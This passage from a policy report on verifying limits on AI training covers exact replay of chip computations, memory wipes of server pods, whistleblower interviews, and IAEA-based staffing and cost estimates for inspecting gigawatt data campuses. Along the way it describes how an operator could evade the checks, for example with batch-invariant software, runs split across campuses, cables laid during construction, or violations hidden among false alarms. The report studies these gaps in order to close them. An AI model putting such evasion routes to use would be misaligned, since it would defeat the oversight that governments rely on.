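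Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia accelerator. In one test on part of a model with four billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values matched those of the real chip.

Exact replay can sometimes expose hidden work, because secretly adding a request to a batch usually changes the rounding in the declared answers. But Cankaya found exceptions. Batch size stopped making a difference when the chips were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and when they were writing answers, a batch of four sometimes gave the same results as a batch of five. The content of the other requests never had any effect. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's, deliberately makes results independent of batch size, which would hide the extra request completely. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that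 leaves a trace, but a forbidden job that ran separately from the declared ones would still leave no trace in their answers.

The amount of computation needed for checking depends on how many records the verifier samples. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, about three large server processors could repeat that much work in a day, not counting the extra computation needed to imitate the AI chips. Cankaya expects imitation to multiply the work by at least ten. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the multiplier at around 10,000, which would mean roughly 30,000 processors. If the expert is right, the verifier would do better to run the checks on real AI chips and withhold the claimed answers from them.

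The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia hardware. Training software is more likely than inference software to contain the races that make exact replay impossible. Race-free alternatives exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them, but *OVIG* still describes exact replay as difficult to use with training software optimized for speed. For now, a verifier can rely on exact replay much more for a hall that serves customers than for one that trains models.

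### Wiping the memory of a pod

A memory wipe interrupts a forbidden training run by erasing its progress. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random data cannot be compressed, so an operator that keeps a hidden file has to discard some of the random data. If we assume that each accelerator has 200 GB of memory, a pod has about 115 TB, and a hidden 1 TB model would displace just under 1% of the random data. Checking about 350 locations would have a 95% chance of revealing that data is missing.

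The operator might fetch the missing data from somewhere else, so the verifier also has to time the answers. Cankaya puts the response time at about 100 nanoseconds for a machine's own working memory, one to two microseconds for another server's memory and several microseconds for a very fast drive. He knows of no demonstration of a device on the network reliably telling one server's memory from another's. Disconnecting the pod is simpler, especially in a sealed hall, where inspectors already know which cables to unplug, but they also have to know how much memory the pod contains.

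Cankaya expects wiping a pod's working memory to take tens of minutes, while wiping built-in drives could take hours. If wiping took every pod in the hall out of use for half an hour a week, the lost use would cost about $1.8 million a year. At five hours a week it would cost about $18 million, so the operator might prefer pods without drives. Amodo has published first experiments, but the work is at an early stage.

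Wipes are most useful when combined with a boundary around each pod. A pod that is wiped weekly and can exchange little data with its neighbors can put at most 3.5 × 10²³ operations into a single model, less than 1% of Llama 3's total. Without pod boundaries, the whole hall could put 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations into one model between wipes. But the operator has to reload its permitted models after each wipe and could also load a saved copy of the forbidden one, so the verifier must check that every reloaded file is on the approved list.

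This is probably the best way to make containment limit computation, because nobody has to interpret the workload. But it limits only the size of a training run, so an approved model could still spend the whole week on forbidden tasks.

### What the staff know

People may know about a forbidden project even if no sensor can identify it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 50 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten people, it would be 18%. The real chances may be much lower, because a government could choose people it trusts and watch them closely.

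Baker and colleagues assume that a state might monitor its employees' phones and computers. They therefore propose that relevant staff regularly visit a building that the verifier controls. Every visit would be the same length, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by a long conversation. Staff could look at their employer's declarations on a supervised computer and say whether these matched their own work. The verifier's representative in the room would not see the screen, which would protect the operator's secrets. The operator's representative would not see it either, which would make it harder to intimidate the employee.

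Interviews with other staff might reveal a violation by accident, since a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and quick to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear.

A sealed hall provides the verifier with a list of everyone who has entered. Technicians could tell the verifier about an unusual repair or a cable that the operator asked them to ignore. But they may not know what the accelerators are computing, and the researchers who do know can work remotely without appearing on the list. The verifier would need to identify these researchers in other ways, for example from publications, social media and the normal staffing of similar projects. As AI systems take over more of the research, there may be fewer people to ask.

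## From secure rooms to gigawatt campuses

Governments have used most of these methods only at sites much smaller than a modern AI campus. The US military's guide specification for shielded rooms covers rooms with less than a thirtieth of the reference hall's floor area. The National Security Agency's data center in Utah, one of the best-known secure computing sites, reportedly draws 65 MW, less than a single reference hall. A one-gigawatt campus has 12.5 of these halls, which together contain 7,500 racks, 540,000 accelerators and about $30 billion of equipment.

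Approval would also take much longer. If a joint team could approve three halls at once and needed 18 months for each group, about as long as a single SCIF usually takes, it would finish the thirteenth hall after seven and a half years. By then the operator would have replaced the accelerators in the first halls.

### What nuclear inspectors have to work with

The IAEA's safeguards department is the nearest existing model for a workforce that could inspect AI data halls. In 2018 it had about 275 inspectors among 918 staff and contractors, according to an IAEA booklet (2020). Its regular budget was €138.6 million, plus €18.9 million in extra contributions. Inspectors carried out 3,011 verifications that year and spent 13,612 days in the field, an average of about ten days for each of the 1,314 sites under safeguards.

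The workload has changed little since then. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. In 2025 they made nearly 3,000 verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps the agency's budget at zero nominal growth, with no increase even for inflation, although demand for its services is rising.

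The average is ten days per site, but a few plants need inspectors around the clock. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the IAEA keeps one inspector on each of three shifts when Japan's Tokai plant is running, and sends more for the monthly inventory. A German plant in Karlsruhe processed 30 tonnes of fuel a year, less than a third of Tokai's throughput, but it also needed inspectors on duty or on call day and night. The cost of constant inspection therefore depends more on the number of posts to staff than on the size of the plant.

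Rokkasho, with about eight times Tokai's capacity, has more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Johnson and Ehinger say safeguards at such a large plant cost more than the IAEA can afford, so the state and the operator have to share the cost. The IAEA's Rokkasho project had a team of about 35 in its final stage, including experts whom other governments provided for free. Japan also has its own inspection body, the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), with branches at Tokai and Rokkasho. NMCC's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff, including 30 inspectors and 40 chemical analysts, and an annual budget of $30 million.

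### Staffing one campus

A data campus would need far more people than any of these plants. Suppose each of its 13 halls (counting the half hall as a whole one) has a loading dock and a staff entrance, with two of the verifier's people at each. It takes about five employees to fill one position around the clock, once weekends, holidays and illness are included. The portals therefore need

13 halls × 2 portals × 2 people × 5 = 260 staff.

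The portal staff would work about 57,000 eight-hour shifts a year, roughly four times the number of days that all IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The staffing estimate also assumes that they live nearby, as the American inspectors at Votkinsk did. IAEA inspectors travel about 100 days a year on average, according to the agency. If each member of the portal staff worked only 100 shifts a year, the verifier would need about 570 of them.

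Repairs and inspections add to the total. The table uses the earlier rates for the reference hall and an assumed work year of 1,600 hours, or 200 days, for each escort or inspector.

| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Portals | Two people at each of 26 portals, day and night | 260 |
| Repair escorts | 250 visits a day, with two escorts for an hour each | 115 |
| Thorough checks after repairs | 300 a year per hall, with two inspectors for a day each | 40 |
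| Inquiries into anomalies | About 900 a year, with two people for two days each | 20 |
| Supervision, picture review and maintenance | A fifth of the staff above | 85 |
| Total | | 520 |

That is nearly twice the number of inspectors the IAEA had for the whole world in 2018. At an assumed $200,000 each, including housing and travel, the 520 inspectors would cost $104 million a year.

The verifier's equipment would also be on an unusual scale for one site.

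| | IAEA safeguards worldwide | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | 24,800 installed in 2018 | 7,500 on racks, or about 200,000 on individual trays |
| Cameras | Nearly 1,400 in 2025 | About 500, at 40 per hall |
| Time on site | Over 14,000 days in 2023 | About 57,000 shifts at the portals alone |
| Inspectors or site staff | About 275 in 2018 | About 520 |

The verifier can buy more seals and cameras, and software can check many of the pictures. It is much harder to find 520 people who can follow a server repair, have security clearance from their own government and are willing to live beside a data center in a rival country.

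### Materials, labor and disputes

MIRI estimates that the enclosure and other defenses around an eight-rack pod would cost $35,000 to $150,000. For the campus's roughly 940 pods, that comes to $33 million to $141 million. The verifier's staff would cost about $416 million over the hardware's four-year life, passing the low estimate after about four months and the high one after 16. MIRI also expects guarding and inspection to matter more than the cost of the enclosures.

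Over four years, materials and labor would together cost 1.5% to 1.9% of the price of the racks. That is well below the 10% ceiling that Cankaya set for a retrofit but above his ideal of 1%.

The materials should get cheaper per pod as orders grow. The steel sheets for one enclosure weigh about half a tonne and cost only $310 to $445, so most of the cost is in shaping and fitting them. But the power filters could delay the whole project. With 64 power cables per pod, the campus needs about 60,000 filters, which are mostly made by hand. If one worker could assemble one filter a day, the order would take 240 worker-years. Somebody would have to set up a production line well before an agreement took effect.

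Labor offers fewer savings of this kind because each portal needs its own staff, however many campuses there are. Disputes may be the worst of the three. The campus would have 12.5 times as many anomalies as one hall, or about 900 a year. If each inquiry took two days, about five would be open at a time, whereas a single hall would have none open on most days. Diplomats could no longer attend to each case, and a serious one might wait in the same queue as clerical errors such as mistyped serial numbers.

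With more halls, false alarms also reach a suspicious level by chance more often. A single hall that averages six false alarms a month would reach the suspicious level of 13 only about once in nine years, but on a campus of 13 such halls, this would happen more than once a year. Raising the threshold to 15 would reduce that to about once every four or five years for the whole campus, but an operator could then hide slightly more among the false alarms.

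On a gigawatt campus, small percentages are large amounts. A 0.5% error on a single campus-wide power meter is 5 MW, enough to run 38 racks. If the operator left 1% of the campus's chip-hours unexplained over 90 days, it could use them for 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. The verifier should therefore meter each hall separately and cap unexplained computing at a fixed number of operations for the whole campus, because a percentage limit would allow more as the campus grew.

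### Construction, new hardware and tenants

The staffing estimate assumes a finished campus, but operators often build in stages. Axios reports that the campus Digital Realty is building near its test hall in Ashburn could eventually include 13 data centers and cost more than $10 billion over the next decade. If the company spread the work evenly, it would open a new building about every nine months, and working halls would stand next to construction sites for most of that decade.

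Construction gives an operator many chances to reach a sealed hall from outside. A crew digging a trench for the next building could lay an undeclared cable toward the previous one, and trucks full of equipment would be a normal sight on the site. Fencing off the finished halls and inspecting every trench and duct that crosses the fence would be cheaper than watching every builder as closely as the Soviets did in Washington. The new hall would still need close supervision at the key stages.

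Replacing the hardware creates more work later. If racks last four years, about five would arrive and five would leave on an average day. Reading the new accelerators' serial numbers would take only about three hours a day. However, an operator would more likely replace a whole hall at once, because a new generation often needs different power and cooling. If each refit took four months, on average one of the 13 halls would be open at any time. The verifier would have to scan each refitted hall again and might need new enclosures and filters, so it could have to spend the $33 million to $141 million again every four years.

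Companies like Digital Realty rent out space, and several tenants may share a campus or even a hall. The landlord controls the building, power and cooling, while each tenant controls its own servers and network. The landlord may have no right to open a tenant's cage, and a tenant may not know what is beyond its own space, so the host government would have to bind both by law. The verifier would also want a separate boundary and power meter for each tenant, so that one company's violation did not cast doubt on all the others.

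Tenants could help the verifier too. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley, a commercial site in New York State. Utilities that sent fuel there usually had an independent agent check the measurements used for their bills, and Ehinger and Johnson say these checks became the basis for the IAEA's own procedures. In a shared hall, the verifier could check the landlord's figures against each tenant's electricity bills. This evidence would be weak if the government could order the landlord and tenants to give matching false figures, and stronger if some tenants were foreign companies.

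Training across several campuses creates a separate problem for the verifier. One campus could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 21 days, and two working together would need less than 11. If an agreement banned training runs above that size, the operator could split a forbidden run between two campuses and declare each half as a separate, permitted run. Even a perfect seal on either campus would not reveal the split, so the verifier would need to combine both sites' records and monitor the links between them.

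### Retrofitting sites that already exist

Most of the data halls that matter will already be running when an agreement is signed, and nuclear experience with retrofits is discouraging. Ehinger and Johnson describe installing data lines in the finished plant at Tokai as nearly impossible. The IAEA wanted a system there that could take samples without an inspector present, but concluded that adding one would be too intrusive and expensive. A plan to improve the plant's safeguards began in 1987 with 28 tasks and lasted about ten years.

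A data hall should be easier to change because people can walk around in it safely and it already has routes for cables. The main cost may be downtime. A pod loses about $22,000 in value each day, so closing each of the campus's pods for two days to fit an enclosure would cost about $41 million, more than MIRI's low estimate for all the materials. Crews working on five pods at a time would need about a year to finish them all.

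If time were short, MIRI would start with the channels that an operator can exploit without hidden hardware, namely radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines. Inspectors could add the other defenses as factories produced more filters. This order seems sensible, but the parties would have to accept weaker assurance in the first years and record which violations the partial system could miss.

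### Why large campuses may be easier to watch

Size also helps the verifier. The campus's 540,000 accelerators could instead be spread over 108 sites with 5,000 each, the number in Scher and Thiergart's example. With two portals per site, the verifier would have to staff 216 portals instead of 26. It would also need 108 perimeters, 108 sets of drawings and inspectors who spent much of their time traveling. Nuclear inspectors cover more than 1,300 sites, which is possible only because most sites need just a few visits a year.

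Large sites are also hard to hide. The Axios reporter could see several electricity substations around the Digital Realty campus, and some data centers have cooling towers visible from outside. Satellites should be able to spot a gigawatt campus long before it opens, because a campus that size takes years to build and needs very large power connections. This helps the verifier count the major sites.

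A campus of this size can also afford the 520 staff. Its racks lose about $7.5 billion in value each year, more than 70 times what the staff cost. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $530 million a year, about five times as much as the staff. Large operators already pay for guards, fences and entry checks, and the verifier can use some of the same facilities.

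The problem is who would pay for the inspectors. The staff for two campuses would cost about as much as the IAEA's entire safeguards budget in 2018, and the agency's member states have been reluctant to raise that budget. According to the IAEA, nuclear material under safeguards grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018, while the budget lagged behind. A data-hall inspectorate that relied on voluntary increases would probably fall behind much faster, because AI campuses are growing more quickly than nuclear power. A fee of about $55,000 on each new rack, or 1.4% of its price, would cover the staff for four years. The host government should pay it in advance, so that an operator under suspicion could not stop the inspections by withholding money.

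These advantages depend on operators continuing to build large campuses. An agreement that put heavy inspections only on the largest sites would give operators a reason to build many smaller ones, especially as new training methods need less bandwidth between sites. The threshold for inspection therefore has to be well below a gigawatt, even if most of the verifier's staff work at the biggest sites.

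### Reducing the work

The most effective way to reduce staff is to use fewer portals. If the operator connected its 13 halls with sealed corridors to form four blocks, each with one loading dock and one staff entrance, the portals would need 80 people instead of 260. Opening the docks for only one eight-hour shift a day would reduce that to about 55. With the same number of escorts and inspectors, the campus would need about 280 people, at a cost of $56 million a year.

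If the verifier seals several halls as one block, people could move equipment between them without passing a portal. This matters little for a rule that only limits how many accelerators leave the campus, but it matters more if one hall may train models and its neighbor may not. The verifier can address this by keeping separate power meters, network taps and hardware lists for each hall, since none of these needs a guard on duty. A block also has to be finished before the verifier can seal it, so the operator should plan construction stages to match the blocks.

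Standard hall designs would help with almost everything else. Inspectors could learn one layout, carry one set of spare parts and compare scans of different halls to find unexpected changes. But standardization would also help an operator that found a weakness, because a trick that worked in one hall would probably work in all 13. Inspectors also could not check a few halls and assume that the rest were the same. If one of the 13 had a hidden duct, a thorough inspection of four randomly chosen halls would have a 31% chance of including that hall.

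Building one test hall first would expose mistakes before the operator repeated them. Rokkasho's builders made an exact copy of an important measuring tank and tested it elsewhere before installing the real one. Even so, a design flaw that caused false pressure readings came to light only during commissioning, and the operator had to cut away part of the tank's internal structure at great expense. Johnson and Ehinger still strongly recommend such trials and think inspectors should help verify the results. With 13 similar halls, finding a fault in the first would save much more than it would at a single plant.

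The construction contracts should also give inspectors the right to stop work at agreed points and require changes. In the early years of safeguards, states only had to notify the IAEA of a new facility six months before it opened. By then the building was finished, and any safeguards equipment had to be added afterwards. A data hall can be built much faster than a reprocessing plant, so its inspectors would have even less time to require changes. The contracts should set a deadline for the inspectors' decision at each agreed point, since delays to a $2.4 billion hall are expensive.

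Remote monitoring can replace some visits and night shifts. The IAEA says it monitored 137 facilities remotely in 2018 and more recently approved routine remote data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. But adding more devices doesn't always save work. Johnson and Ehinger report that reviewing images from Rokkasho's cameras takes inspectors a lot of time even with improved software, and that unattended equipment saves little if it needs constant maintenance. They recommend devices that diagnose their own faults and have parts inspectors can swap on site. If each of the campus's 500 cameras took one picture a minute, they would produce 720,000 pictures a day, so the verifier should use door sensors and seals wherever they can do the same job.

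Random visits save work because the operator cannot predict which hall inspectors will enter next. If inspectors visited two of the 13 halls each day, chosen at random, they would have an 81% chance of entering a particular hall at least once in ten days. If a violation lasted only one day, they would have a 15% chance of entering the hall that day, so the verifier would still need seals and cameras between visits.

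| Response | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of three or four halls | About 180 fewer portal staff | Equipment can move unseen within a block |
| Standard hall design | Less training and faster comparison of scans | One trick may work in every hall |
| Inspection rights in construction contracts | Fewer expensive changes later | Delays, and no help for existing halls |
| Remote monitoring | Fewer night shifts and routine visits | Maintenance and time spent on review |
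| Random visits | Good coverage with a small team | Misses short violations |

The verifier can also inspect some halls more closely than others. The IAEA now puts more effort into the shortest and most sensitive routes to a weapon, and says that in almost all states the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell after it revised its method. A data-hall inspectorate could likewise concentrate on halls with the fastest links between pods, which are the most useful for large training runs, and spend less time on halls whose racks are switched off. It would have to review its priorities after every refit, because new hardware could make a low-priority hall one of the most capable on the campus.

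Sealing one block first would be the best test of these estimates. A block of three halls would still hold almost 130,000 accelerators, but with two portals it would need only about 20 portal staff to cover day and night. The parties could count repairs, false alarms and disputes there for a year before deciding how many people the other blocks need.
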